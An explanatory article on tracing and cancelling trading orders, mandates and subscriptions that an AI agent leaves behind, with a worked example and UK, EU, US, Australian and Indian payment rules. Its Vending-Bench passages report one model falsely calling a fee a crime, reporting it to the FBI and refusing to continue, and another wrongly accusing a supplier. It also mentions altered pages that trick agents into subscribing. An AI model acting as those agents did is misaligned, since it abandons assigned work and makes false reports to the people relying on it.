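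This works only if the broker checks the code and the agent reuses it. An agent that creates a new code after restarting will place a second order. The same could happen if the broker keeps codes for only 24 hours and the agent crashes on Friday and restarts on Monday.

Agents built on language models add another difficulty, because a restarted agent may not repeat its earlier request. It might read the news and decide to bid £79 instead of £80. The new bid is a different order, so it correctly gets a different code, and the broker accepts both orders.

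The identifier also doesn't help with an original order that nobody follows up. If the account holder switches the agent off at 10:04, before it can restart, no second request arrives, so the broker has no duplicate to prevent and order 7001 stays live.

| | The agent restarts and tries again | The agent never restarts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No identifier | Two live orders, up to £8,000, with one missing from the log | One live order, up to £4,000, missing from the log |
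| Identifier saved before sending | One live order, up to £4,000, in the log | One live order, up to £4,000; the log contains only A17 |

In the last case, the saved code is at least a clue that an order may exist, but somebody has to notice the code and ask the broker whether the order exists.

### What a later session doesn't know

Suppose on 2 April, two days after disconnecting the first agent, the account holder asks a second one to cancel any subscriptions they aren't using. The second agent searches the bank and card transactions but finds no payment to the company behind the free trial (e), because the trial is still free. It reports that the job is done, and the £30 charge arrives six days later.

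The merchant's reminder could have alerted someone, but it may have gone to the first agent's own mailbox. In the experiments for *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers encouraged agents to set up email accounts. The agents replied to routine messages themselves and passed unusual or suspicious ones to their owners. An agent working this way could easily treat a trial reminder as routine.

Even a single agent can lose track of what it has done. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. At each step, the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (roughly 20,000 words), though it could also keep notes. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this window filled up after an average of 51 simulated days. At that pace, a good-til-cancelled order from the first day would no longer be in the window well before a broker's 90-day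 limit, so the agent would lose track of it unless it had made a note and later read it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never retrieved it. In its most profitable run, it ordered new products when the vending machine ran low, even though it already had stock in storage. An agent that checks only part of its records could place a second trading order in the same way.

Giving the agent a longer history didn't solve the problem either. Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, and it performed worse with more. That was one small model from before 2025, so the result may not apply to current models.

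### A fee that continued after the business "closed"

In one *Vending-Bench* run, a model acted as if its own announcement had ended a recurring charge. Each simulated business started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. The model could order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the business couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times.

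The shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model tried to stock the machine with products that hadn't arrived yet. It also misread the rules and concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It then sent out notices that the business was closing, but the $2 fee continued. The model, which by its own count had lost $24, called the charges unauthorised, reported them to the FBI as a financial crime and refused to carry on.

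The closure consisted only of emails, which had no effect on the fee. An account holder makes a similar mistake by disconnecting an agent and assuming that its payments will stop. But the fee was part of the simulation and the model hadn't set it up, so the run isn't an example of an agent leaving a payment behind. It was also one of five runs by a model that is now old. *AutoVend* (2026), a later study of agents that run vending machines, reports that the researchers have since extended the test to a simulated year.

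Several models assumed an order had arrived because it was the expected delivery date, when the products came later that day. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and then spent weeks accusing the supplier of keeping the money. An agent might misread a pending payment in the same ways, either recording it as complete and no longer checking it, or deciding it had failed and sending another.

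### How often it happens

None of these experiments measured how often agents leave live orders or payments behind when they stop. The crash and retry cases are worked examples rather than recorded incidents.

The experiments with web agents ended too early to show agents leaving unwanted orders or payments in place. Cuvin and colleagues stopped each attempt when the agent finished or reached 15 steps. Guo and colleagues recorded whether an agent left a box ticked, but the box existed only in the altered page, so it couldn't lead to a real subscription. Backlund and Petersson followed their agents for much longer, but with simulated money. The closest evidence from real payments is the card-network study of forgotten subscriptions, which covered people's subscriptions before agents could buy them.

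Robinhood has published how many accounts customers have opened for agents, but not how many orders are still open when a customer disconnects an agent. A broker could count these orders from its own records, since it has the time of each disconnection and a list of open orders. It could also count how many of them the customer cancels within a week and how many later fill. Subscriptions would be harder to count, because the broker or card issuer knows when the agent was disconnected, while the merchant knows whether the subscription is still active.

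## How can the account holder find everything an agent left?

On 1 April, the day after disconnecting the agent, the account holder starts looking for what it left. No single screen shows all six items, because each institution stores only what it needs for its own work.

The account holder has to check their broker, bank, card and merchant accounts. They also have to check the agent's own log and mailbox, so they should copy both before deleting the agent.

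### Open orders and schedules at the broker

Orders (a) and (b) are in the broker's list of open orders. At Robinhood, every order an agent places appears in the Activity section of the agent's separate account and in the customer's overall history. A history mixes live orders with filled and cancelled ones, so the account holder has to check the status of each. A buy order from early March may be listed far below many later trades.

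A tool may cover only one kind of investment. The order-history tool that Robinhood first gave to agents returns only share orders, so an agent that used it to list open orders could miss an open options order.

Recurring investments are easier to overlook. Suppose the agent told the broker to buy £100 of a fund on the 15th of every month. The broker stores the schedule and creates a new order on each date, so on 1 April there is no open order. Brokers often show these schedules on a different screen from open orders, and an agent's own automations may be on another. The second half of a bracket order may also be easy to miss, because some brokers show it only in the details of the first order.

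### What a bank can list

A UK bank's app normally shows standing orders, scheduled payments and direct debits, though not always on the same page. An account holder with several banks can use a budgeting app that reads all the accounts through open banking. The app has to request each kind of instruction separately. Oracle's *UK Open Banking API v4*, a table of the connections that its banking software supports, has separate entries for direct debits, standing orders and scheduled payments, but none for merchants that have stored a card's details.

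Oracle marks all three entries as conditional, so a bank may not offer every one. Open Banking UK's *Read-Write API Specifications* allow a bank to either reject or successfully process a request for permission to read a list it doesn't provide. A budgeting app might therefore show no scheduled payments for an account that has one. The bank's own app is the safer place to look for (f).

The direct debit list can include a mandate that the supplier has never used to collect money. Open Banking UK's *Direct Debits* defines the list as the direct debits set up on an account. It requires the name of the collecting firm, but the date and amount of the last collection are optional. A blank date could mean that the supplier has never collected, as with (d), or that the bank doesn't supply the date.

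Account holders can also check their saved payees, which Santander's *Open Banking Account Information* includes alongside direct debits and standing orders if the customer consents. They can look for any unfamiliar name among the scheduled transfers, though an unfamiliar payee doesn't prove that a payment is waiting.

The account holder needs to check variable recurring payment (VRP) consents separately, because Oracle's table has no entry for reading them. They normally appear on the bank's page for companies connected to the account. The provider that holds the consent may also have its own page for them. Open Banking UK strongly encourages this, but regulation doesn't require it.

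### The list a bank must supply when a customer switches

The European Union's *Directive 2014/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires banks to hand over a list of recurring payments when a consumer moves to a new bank. The new bank has two business days after the customer gives authorisation to ask the old one for the list, and the old bank has five to send it. Customers can ask for a copy. The directive also gives consumers free access to the information either bank holds about their existing standing orders and direct debits.

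The list can miss some of the payments an agent set up. It includes existing standing orders and "available information" on direct debit mandates. For creditor-driven direct debits, where the payee holds the mandate, it includes those the payee collected in the previous 13 months, which is long enough to catch a yearly payment. If (d) were a euro direct debit of this kind, the old bank might not know about it until the first bill. The directive also doesn't mention single scheduled transfers, so a list that followed its wording would leave out (f), the largest of the four payments.

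### What a card issuer knows

Some card issuers' apps list merchants that have stored the customer's card. These lists are partial because the issuer has to compile them from other records. The card network has a record of which merchant holds a network token, but if a merchant has stored the plain card number, the issuer may have to infer the arrangement from the merchant's charges.

For the free trial (e), the issuer received the £0 account check on 25 March and could use its code for recurring charges to warn the customer two weeks before the first payment. The check wouldn't appear on a statement because no money moved. So it's worth looking in the card app for stored merchants, but an empty list doesn't rule out a trial.

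### Australia's register of payment agreements

A central register can show a payment permission before anyone uses it. In Australia's PayTo system, a business asks to take payments from a bank account by creating an agreement. These agreements are stored centrally, and payers view and manage them in their own bank's website or app, according to the *PayTo Service Overview* (2025) from Australian Payments Plus, which runs the system.

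The register is called the Mandate Management Service. It holds every mandate created by the participating banks and payment companies, according to ANZ's *Learn about PayTo*, a guide from one of Australia's largest banks. It records each mandate's status and any changes to it, but not the payments made under it. The payer can therefore find an unused mandate there, but has to check their bank transactions to see how much an active one has cost.

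Defence Bank's *How will I be able to manage my PayTo agreements?* lists what a payer can do in the app:

- accept or decline a new agreement;
- pause, resume or cancel an existing one;
- change the account that pays;
- accept or decline changes that the merchant proposes.

If (d) were a PayTo agreement, the agent couldn't have set it up just by filling in the supplier's form. The account holder would also have had to accept it in the banking app, unless the agent could do that too. The agreement would be in the app on 1 April even though the supplier hadn't billed.

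Existing direct debits can enter the register without this step. A merchant may write to customers to say that it will take future payments through PayTo. ANZ tells its business customers that the new agreement will then appear as already active. The merchant must wait at least five days before the first debit, and customers who object have to contact the merchant. A direct debit that an agent set up in March could therefore appear as a new agreement in July, even if the agent lost its access months earlier.

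The register covers only PayTo, so it omits card subscriptions and ordinary direct debits. Some accounts, including ANZ's home loans and personal loans, can't use PayTo. The payee gives the bank the amount and frequency, and ANZ makes the customer responsible for checking them. Agreements may be stored centrally, but the banks' guides describe managing them through each bank's own app. At Macquarie, for example, a customer can move an agreement to another eligible Macquarie account or to a registered PayID, which is a phone number, email address or other identifier linked to an account. Someone with accounts at two banks would need to check both apps.

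### India's AutoPay mandates

India has a similar permission on a much larger scale. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people pay from their bank accounts through apps such as Google Pay and PhonePe. Its AutoPay feature, launched in 2020, lets a business collect recurring payments under a mandate. The ten largest banks handled nearly 1.8 billion AutoPay transactions in July 2026, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Mint's *NPCI to let users port UPI AutoPay mandates across apps* (2026).

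Until recently, users often had to open several apps to see all their mandates, even if every payment came from the same bank account. An account holder who normally used one app could miss a mandate that an agent had created through another.

Kanchwala (2025), in *Big News! All AutoPay Mandates To Be Viewable & Manageable*, reported that users of UPI, India's instant payment system, would be able to view and manage every mandate from any UPI app by the end of that year. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, was still developing the feature in June 2026, according to Angel One's *NPCI Plans Unified E-Mandate Tracking Feature Across All UPI Payment Apps* (2026). By then, NPCI planned to show mandates from other apps but send users back to the original app to pause, change or cancel one.

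On 10 September 2026, NPCI launched My UPI, a customer support service that shows mandates across banks and apps in one place. *NPCI launches tap-to-pay, unified UPI services window* (Kayastha, 2026) also describes a "safety switch" that declines UPI debits if the customer suspects fraud. Business Standard's *UPI gets new features* (2026) gives much the same account. Neither article covers whether users can cancel a mandate inside My UPI, so the account holder may still need the app in which the agent created it.

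The list may also include mandates that nobody uses any more. In a circular to banks, NPCI described merchants that "soft delete" mandates, which the user's app still shows as active. NPCI told the merchants' banks to stop the practice.

Google Pay also notifies UPI users 24 hours before an AutoPay debit, according to Google's *Manage AutoPay*, and they can open the notification to pause or cancel the mandate with their UPI PIN. If (e) used AutoPay, the account holder would get the notification on 7 April. Google makes an exception for automatic top-ups of road-toll tags and transit cards, which have no fixed date and may be harder to anticipate.

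### Searching past payments for a pattern

Where no list exists, software can look for subscriptions in past transactions. A simple method groups payments by payee and looks for similar amounts at regular intervals. It needs at least two payments to measure an interval.

The table applies this method to the example, along with an invented variant of (e) that costs £300 a year.

| Item | First payment | When the method finds it | Total paid by then |
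| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (c) Standing order | April | May | £400, to the account holder's own savings |
| (d) Direct debit | When the supplier first collects | After the second bill, if the amounts are similar | Two bills |
| (e) Monthly subscription | 8 April | 8 May | £60 |
| Annual version of (e) | 8 April | 8 April the following year | £600 |
| (f) Scheduled transfer | 1 June | Never, because there is only one payment | £1,500 |

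With its 14-day trial, the annual subscription would stay hidden until its second charge, 379 days after the agent signed up. If the software can access only the last 13 months of transactions, the account holder would also need to run the search within about a month after that charge. Later, the first charge is no longer included and the second looks like a one-off purchase. Software that keeps its own copy of older transactions avoids this problem.

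Two £30 petrol purchases a month apart could look like a subscription. Requiring a third payment would reduce such false alarms, but the method wouldn't find (e) until 8 June, after £90 had left the account. The method can also miss recurring payments whose amounts vary. If the electricity bill rose from £80 to £140, software that allowed a 10% difference would treat the two payments as unrelated.

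The method can't find the two trading orders, since an unfilled order involves no payment. It also misses a mandate whose collections keep failing, which can stay off the list of completed payments until the account has enough money and the mandate starts to collect. Such failures may be common in India. Angel One reports that only about 30% of the AutoPay transactions routed through State Bank of India were approved, and that insufficient balances were a major cause of the failures.

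An issuer can identify a recurring charge sooner than a budgeting app because it receives the codes that mark the charge as recurring. It could flag (e) on 8 April, after one payment. The account holder can also catch it after one payment by reading every charge from an unfamiliar merchant instead of waiting for software to find a pattern. This is also the best way to catch an annual plan that the agent paid for in March, which would appear on the March statement as an ordinary purchase.

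### Which items did the agent create?

Finding an instruction doesn't show who set it up. The account holder may have forgotten a standing order of their own, or a partner may have added one to a joint account. If the account holder knows who created the instruction, they can tell whether to look for the reason in the agent's log, and they won't blame the agent for someone else's subscription.

An account or card that only the agent uses shows most clearly what the agent left. If only the agent uses a card number, every merchant that charges the card must have got the number through the agent. Robinhood's separate account likewise identifies the agent's trades, provided the customer doesn't also trade there. This evidence is weaker if two agents share the account, and it doesn't help with (c) and (f) if the agent set them up from the main current account.

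An agent can mark individual orders with identifiers. In the earlier crash example, the agent sent the code A17 with its order. If it began every code with the same letters, the account holder could search the broker's records for those letters, as long as the broker stores and displays the codes. With a standing order, the agent could put a label in the payment reference, though a landlord may need that space for a tenancy number. The agent can't label a direct debit this way, because the supplier chooses the reference. Open Banking UK's direct debit fields also don't record who filled in the form.

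The agent's log can show why an instruction exists, which an institution's record rarely does. The log might show that stop order (b) protects a holding the account holder needs for a house deposit. But a crash can leave an order out of the log, and a subscription may be missing because a website tricked the agent into signing up without noticing.

The account holder can compare lists from before and after the agent's work without relying on the log. If they saved the broker's and bank's lists on 1 March, any new entry on 1 April needs an explanation. The saved copy also shows changes to existing entries, such as a standing order that the agent raised from £150 to £200. The new entries will include anything the account holder set up in March, but people can usually recognise their own recent work.

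Dates alone are less reliable. A mandate can reach the bank up to ten working days after the agent submits the form, and a direct debit that moves to PayTo can get a new creation date much later, so an item dated after 31 March may still be the agent's.

A payment system could label an agent's payments if the agent were a separate user. NPCI has prepared a framework for agent payments that would build on UPI Circle, in which an account holder delegates payments to a secondary user, according to *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026). The plan also relies on Reserve Pay, which blocks money for later debits for up to 90 days, so an account holder would also have to look for money that an agent had left blocked. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported that the project was on hold by 11 September while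 NPCI worked on safeguards.

### Reconciling three lists on 1 April

To reconcile the agent's log, the institutions' current lists and past transactions, the account holder matches their entries one by one and then explains any left unmatched.

Suppose the log is incomplete. The agent crashed after placing (a), so the log contains a plan to buy 50 shares but no order number. The agent filled in the electricity supplier's form for (d) on 10 March but never saved its notes from that session. It recorded the other four items properly.

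| Item | Agent's log | Institutions' lists | Past transactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Buy order | A plan, with no order number | Broker's open orders | Nothing |
| (b) Stop order | Recorded | Broker's open orders | Nothing |
| (c) Standing order | Recorded | Bank's standing orders | Nothing |
| (d) Direct debit | Missing | Bank's direct debits | Nothing |
| (e) Free trial | Recorded, with the merchant's name | Nothing | Nothing |
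| (f) Scheduled transfer | Recorded | Bank's scheduled payments | Nothing |

The account holder starts with the institutions' lists, because they show the instructions that will execute. These lists contain five of the six items. Each one should match a single entry in the log. If the broker has two orders to buy 50 shares at £80 but the plan in the log accounts for only one, the other is probably a duplicate from a retry.

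The direct debit (d) has no match in the log. The account holder can identify it from the supplier's name, or by noticing that it wasn't on the bank's list on 1 March.

The remaining log entry, for (e), matches nothing at the broker or the bank. An unmatched entry can mean that the agent recorded something that never took effect, or that the instruction is with someone the account holder hasn't asked yet. Here it is with the merchant, whose website should show the trial if the account holder can log in.

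Without the log, only the merchant would have a clear record of (e) on 1 April, and the account holder wouldn't know which merchant to ask. The sign-up email of 25 March might include the name. Searching both the account holder's mailbox and the agent's for words such as "trial", "subscription" and "renewal" takes a few minutes. If the search finds nothing, the first sign of (e) may be the £30 charge on 8 April.

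A search on 1 April may also miss a direct debit that the agent set up in its last days, because the mandate may not have reached the bank yet. A second search in the second half of April should find any late mandate and the first subscription charge.

A firm with many agents can also estimate how many items it has missed with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the agents' logs contain 400 orders, the brokers' lists contain 450, and 360 are in both. The logs include 360 of the brokers' 450 orders, or 80%. If the logs also include 80% of all orders, the total is 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500. The logs and lists together contain 490 different orders (400 + 450 − 360), so about ten are still missing.

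The estimate assumes that an order missing from the logs is as likely as any other to be on a broker's list. It will be too low if the same orders tend to be missing from both, for example because the firm has forgotten an account at one broker and an agent using that account kept no log. Free trials don't belong in the calculation, because neither brokers nor banks list them.

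## How are these orders and payments cancelled?

Once the account holder has a list of what the agent left, they have to cancel each unwanted item with whoever acts on it.

| Instruction | Whom to tell | Latest time | What confirms it | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTC or conditional order | The broker | Before it fills | The status "cancelled", with the number of shares filled | Any trade that has already happened |
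| Standing order or scheduled transfer | The payer's bank | In the UK and EU, the end of the business day before payment | Its removal from the bank's list of future payments | Any debt it was meant to pay |
| Direct debit | The payer's bank, and the payee | The same in the UK and EU; three business days before in the US | The mandate's status at the bank | The contract and any unpaid bill |
| Recurring card payment | The merchant, and the card issuer if the merchant doesn't stop | The merchant's own cut-off; for a UK issuer, the business day before | The merchant's message, then no charge on the next billing date | The contract, if the account holder told only the issuer |

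### When a cancellation loses the race

Pressing "cancel" sends the broker a request. If the order rests at an exchange, the broker has to pass the request on, and the order can still trade until the exchange acts. For example, if the share in (a) has fallen to just above £80 when the account holder presses the button, the order could still trade if the price reaches £80 before the exchange cancels it.

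| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 10:00:00.0 | The account holder presses "cancel" |
| 10:00:00.2 | The broker forwards the request |
| 10:00:00.3 | Somebody sells 30 shares at £80, and the exchange matches them with order (a) |
| 10:00:00.4 | The request arrives, and the exchange cancels the other 20 shares |

The account now owns 30 shares that cost £2,400. If the seller had offered 50, the exchange would have rejected the request, because nothing would have been left to cancel.

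An order to buy at £80 carries no such risk while the share is at £100. The risk is greater for a stop order like (b), because a falling price prompts people to look at it, and once the price touches £85 the order usually sells almost at once.

A "cancel requested" status therefore doesn't confirm that an order has been cancelled. If the account holder enters a new order for 50 shares at £75 before the broker confirms that (a) is cancelled, both orders could fill, at a total cost of £7,750.

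Sometimes the broker can't process a cancellation. According to Robinhood's *Cancel or replace an order*, customers can cancel any pending order, with exceptions around the market's opening and during trading halts. Between 9:20 and 9:30 am New York time, they can't cancel an order for a fraction of a share if they placed it outside trading hours. If they ask between 9:25 and 9:30 to cancel a regular-hours order (including a GTC order) for a Nasdaq-listed share, the order stays pending until the opening auction, where it may execute.

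While trading in a stock is halted, Robinhood accepts requests to cancel fractional orders but doesn't process them until trading resumes. If Robinhood had already sent the order to the market, the customer can't cancel it, and it executes when the halt ends. An agent that buys shares in round dollar amounts will often create fractional orders. Exchanges often halt trading in a stock because of important news, so the price after the halt may be very different from the one the agent saw.

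### Stopping bank payments in the UK and EU

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 let a UK payer cancel a future-dated payment or a direct debit until the end of the business day before it is due. The EU has the same deadline, and the April 2026 text of its planned Payment Services Regulation keeps it (Council of the EU, 2026).

The account holder can cancel one payment or withdraw consent to the whole series. Withdrawing consent is safer, because any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised and the bank has to refund it. If the account holder asks the bank only to skip April's £200, the standing order resumes in May.

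After the deadline, the payer needs the bank's agreement to cancel and, for a direct debit, the payee's agreement too. Under the EU text, the bank may charge for a late cancellation if its contract allows. If a scheduled transfer has already gone to the right account, the payer generally has to ask the recipient to send it back.

Direct debits are easier to reverse. The UK's Direct Debit Guarantee entitles the payer to a full and immediate refund from their bank if the supplier or the bank makes an error. The payer can also cancel at any time through the bank, and any collection after that would count as an error. A mistake by the agent probably wouldn't count if the supplier collected the announced amount on the announced date. The supplier could also point out that it had sent the notice to the address on the form, even if only the agent read that mailbox.

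EuroCommerce (2025), a retail trade body, describes the current refund right for SEPA direct debits in euros as unconditional within eight weeks, so the payer doesn't need to show an error. If the supplier in (d) collected €80 on 20 April, the account holder could reclaim it until 15 June but would still owe for the electricity. The current limit is 13 months for a debit the payer never authorised.

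An EU regulation from 2012 also lets consumers tell their bank to cap the amount or frequency of SEPA direct debits, block particular payees, or allow only the payees they name. An account holder who allows only their landlord and electricity supplier blocks collections under every other mandate an agent created, without having to find those mandates first.

### The three-business-day rule in the US

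US consumers can stop a preauthorised transfer by telling their bank, orally or in writing, at least three business days before its scheduled date. eCFR's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*, the federal government's online copy of this part of Regulation E, allows the bank to require customers to confirm an oral instruction in writing within 14 days. The oral instruction lapses if the customer doesn't provide the required confirmation.

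If a US supplier plans to debit $80 on Thursday 8 April 2027, the account holder has to call the bank by Monday 5 April to stop it. If the bank asks for written confirmation and doesn't receive it, the stop lapses on 19 April, and the bank can pay the debit due in May.

Stopping one debit is different from revoking the permission behind it. The US consumer finance regulator's official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, requires a bank that knows the permission has ended to block all future debits the payee sends under it, without waiting for the payee to stop sending them. The bank may ask for proof that the customer has told the payee, and may resume paying if the proof doesn't arrive within 14 days.

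Regulation E defines preauthorised transfers as ones that recur at regular intervals, so a single transfer like (f) is outside this right. Whether a US customer could cancel it would depend mainly on the bank's terms. *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, an older version of the official commentary, also excludes payments that the customer has to start each month.

### Stopping a card series

The merchant is the best place to cancel (e), because it can end both the charges and the contract. If the merchant ignores the request, or the account holder can't use the login the agent created, the card issuer can block the charges. UK law on withdrawing consent to a series of payments also covers card payments, so the issuer can't require the account holder to get the merchant's agreement first.

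A card issuer may be unable to identify one merchant's charges in its own system. For US debit cards, the CFPB commentary lets the issuer use a third party to block them, as long as no money leaves the account. Visa and Mastercard run such services. The issuer registers the stop, and the network declines matching charges when the merchant requests them. The decline carries a code that marks the series as cancelled, so the merchant knows not to try again.

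The block depends on recognising the merchant, so a charge may get through if the company bills the same subscription under a different merchant number. The account holder should check the next two statements for this. Replacing the card is less reliable, because an account updater may pass the new card number to the merchant.

Regulation E's right to stop payments covers debit cards but not credit cards. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the US law firm Goodwin, explains that credit card customers can dispute charges for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. The merchant usually bears the loss. This right might help an account holder who refused to accept a printer, but it is weaker for a subscription that worked exactly as described.

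An early EU proposal would have extended the eight-week unconditional refund to all merchant-initiated transactions, including card payments. An account holder who noticed (e) in late May could then have reclaimed both £30 charges without giving a reason. Vixio, a regulatory news service, reports that trade associations objected in August 2025, partly because cards already have a dispute process. The Council of the EU's text keeps the unconditional right for direct debits only.

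Card customers would still have a narrower right to claim a refund within eight weeks if their permission didn't specify an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. A £1,000 automatic top-up that an agent ran up might qualify. The £30 charge in (e) wouldn't, because the merchant stated the price at sign-up.

### Where the EU regulation stands

The EU's Payment Services Regulation was not yet law in late November 2026. The Council adopted its position on 29 October. On 19 November, Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) described the text as awaiting adoption by the European Parliament. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* gives 14 December as the provisional date for the vote. Parliament could still amend or reject the text, but only by an absolute majority of its members.

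Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. The Paypers expects the main refund and open banking rules to apply between November 2028 and January 2029 if the EU publishes the regulation between mid-January and the end of March 2027. Until then, the existing directive, PSD2, applies through national laws.

Two changes would help customers deal with payments left behind by agents. Banks would have to provide a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw their open banking permissions. The Council of the EU text would also require banks to let customers set spending limits, including on credit transfers. A limit raised remotely would take effect after four hours, unless the customer had changed or switched off the delay, so an agent with access to the settings couldn't normally raise the limit and spend the money at once.

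### The contract behind the payment

A payment instruction sets out how a bank or merchant collects money. Whether the account holder owes the money depends on their contract with the payee. If they cancel direct debit (d) but keep using the electricity, they will still get a bill, perhaps with a late fee and without the discount some suppliers give for paying by direct debit.

The difference can be expensive when the contract has a minimum term. Suppose (e) had committed the account holder to 12 months at £30 a month. If the issuer blocks every charge, the merchant may still claim the £360, pass the debt to a collection agency or report it to a credit reference agency. The merchant's notices may go to the agent's mailbox, so the account holder might first hear about the debt from the collection agency.

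It is therefore better to cancel the contract first and keep the merchant's confirmation, then block the payments if they continue. UK consumers can generally withdraw from an online contract within 14 days, but they can lose that right sooner if they agree to immediate access to digital content. For a contract that began on 25 March, the period ends on 8 April.

Account holders keep these rights when an agent makes the purchase. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to purchases through AI agents. An account holder misled by a hidden subscription can use the same law as one who signed up personally, though it may be harder to prove what the page showed the agent.

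### Does an agent's mistake make a payment unauthorised?

Suppose the account holder asked for one payment of £1,500 to a builder, a retry created two, and the builder is slow to return the extra money. The bank has to refund the second payment if it was unauthorised. Otherwise, the account holder has to recover the money from the builder or the company behind the agent.

The argument that both payments were authorised is strongest in the US. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised to make transfers (quoted in Moyer, 2023, *Regulation E*). The CFPB defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account. Under the older commentary, a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is fully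 liable when that person exceeds their authority.

Goodwin applies the same rule to software and considers the position between customer and bank largely settled. The rule has a practical basis, because the bank received a valid request and could not see the account holder's private instructions. If those instructions limited what the bank could rely on, any customer who regretted a payment could claim that the agent had misunderstood.

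The CBA, a trade association for US retail banks, says more cautiously that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. The exclusion refers to a "person", and software is not a person. A bank could reply that the person is the company running the agent. If the account holder runs the agent on their own computer, the bank could argue that the account holder made the payment with a faulty tool.

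US rules on setting up debits are less clear. Under the CFPB commentary, only the consumer can authorise a preauthorised transfer. A third-party merchant, for example, can't do it for them. The process should show the consumer's identity and agreement, and an account holder could argue that a form completed by an agent shows neither. But a merchant benefits from the payment, which puts it in a different position from a program the consumer chose to act for them.

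The opposing argument, that an agent has authority only to do what it was instructed to do, fits UK and EU law better. Under those laws, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The Council of the EU text also treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party started or changed it without the user's consent. The bank has to prove that the payment was authorised, and a record that it passed the bank's security check isn't necessarily enough. On this argument, the account holder consented to one payment of £1,500, so the second was unauthorised.

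A bank can dispute a claim that an agent's payment was unauthorised. The customer and the bank agree how the customer gives consent, and an agent that follows that procedure appears to give the customer's consent. The payer must also take reasonable steps to keep security details safe, and bears the full loss if they fail to do so through gross negligence. Someone who gave an agent their banking password against the bank's terms could therefore bear the loss even if the payment was unauthorised.

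Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects UK disputes to depend on how these rules on consent, the customer's duties and liability fit together. I can't predict the result from the rules' wording alone, because it doesn't settle whether a private instruction to the agent limits the consent the bank received.

 The wording leaves that question to the courts.

The account holder is better protected if the agent's operator is a regulated payment initiation provider. Under the EU text, the provider can't change the amount or payee, and it must prove that the payment was authorised within its part of the process. The bank refunds the account holder first, then recovers the money from the provider if the provider is liable. In the UK, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects these providers to remain responsible for what their systems do.

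Neither argument helps with a payment that was correct when the agent set it up, such as the £1,500 for the flooded holiday cottage, because that payment was authorised even though it is no longer wanted.

Different rules apply to business payments and to share trades. Goodwin explains that, for US business payments and wire transfers, a bank that follows an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally hold the customer to the payment. Regulation E doesn't cover ordinary share trades, so the broker's contract matters more for (a) and (b). Robinhood's terms for its employee test make automated trades "final and binding" on the account.

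### What regulators and courts have said

By late 2026, UK authorities had not decided whether to change payments rules for AI agents. In March, the FCA committed in its *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) to considering whether changes were needed, as Payment Expert reported. In May, the law firm Freshfields (2026) noted the lack of guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. In July, the government consulted on whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability should change, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*

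In the US, Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) records that Congressman Bill Foster raised the lack of legal certainty at a discussion in June. The payment vendor Chargeflow reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the CFPB in March to change Regulation E so that people who use approved agents keep their right to have errors corrected, which suggests that the existing rule does not already protect them.

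Goodwin cites no court ruling on an AI agent's mistaken payment. It regards the outcome of disputes between users and agent providers as unsettled, and expects it to depend on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. In one of its examples, an agent books a flight connection that matches every stated preference but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never ruled out such a short layover, but would say the ticket obviously had to be usable. Court rulings may be slow to appear because contracts such as Robinhood's send disputes to arbitration.

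### Why notice matters

A company that dismisses its purchasing manager may still have to pay for goods the manager orders the next day if the supplier had good reason to believe the manager still worked there. Lawyers call this apparent authority. It places the risk on the customer because suppliers can't see a customer's internal decisions, and the customer can warn them with a phone call.

Software isn't an agent in this legal sense, but its account holder faces a similar problem. Disconnecting the software at Robinhood notifies Robinhood, but not a shop where the software has its own login and a stored card. If the software is still running and upgrades a £30 plan to £90 on 3 April, the shop sees the same customer account as before.

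Under Regulation E, whether an agent's bank payment counts as authorised depends on when the customer tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission. Suppose an agent has kept a US customer's debit card details and spends $40 on 3 April and $40 on 7 April. If the customer notified the bank on 5 April, the first payment probably counts as authorised and the second doesn't. The customer should give this notice in writing and keep a copy. They still need to cancel the standing instructions separately, because the agent created those while it had permission.

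### Cancelling the six leftovers

Suppose the account holder finishes the search on the morning of Thursday 1 April 2027, and the first standing order payment is due on Monday 5 April.

| Order | Item | Last safe date | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (a) Buy order | 1 April, because it can fill whenever the market is open | Cancel, then check that the broker shows no shares filled |
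| 2 | (b) Stop order | 1 April, for the same reason | Decide whether the holding still needs protection before cancelling |
| 3 | (c) Standing order | Friday 2 April | Keep it, or cancel the whole series at the bank |
| 4 | (e) Free trial | Wednesday 7 April | Cancel with the merchant; if it doesn't confirm, tell the issuer |
| 5 | (d) Direct debit | The business day before the first collection | Check the contract and correct the contact address |
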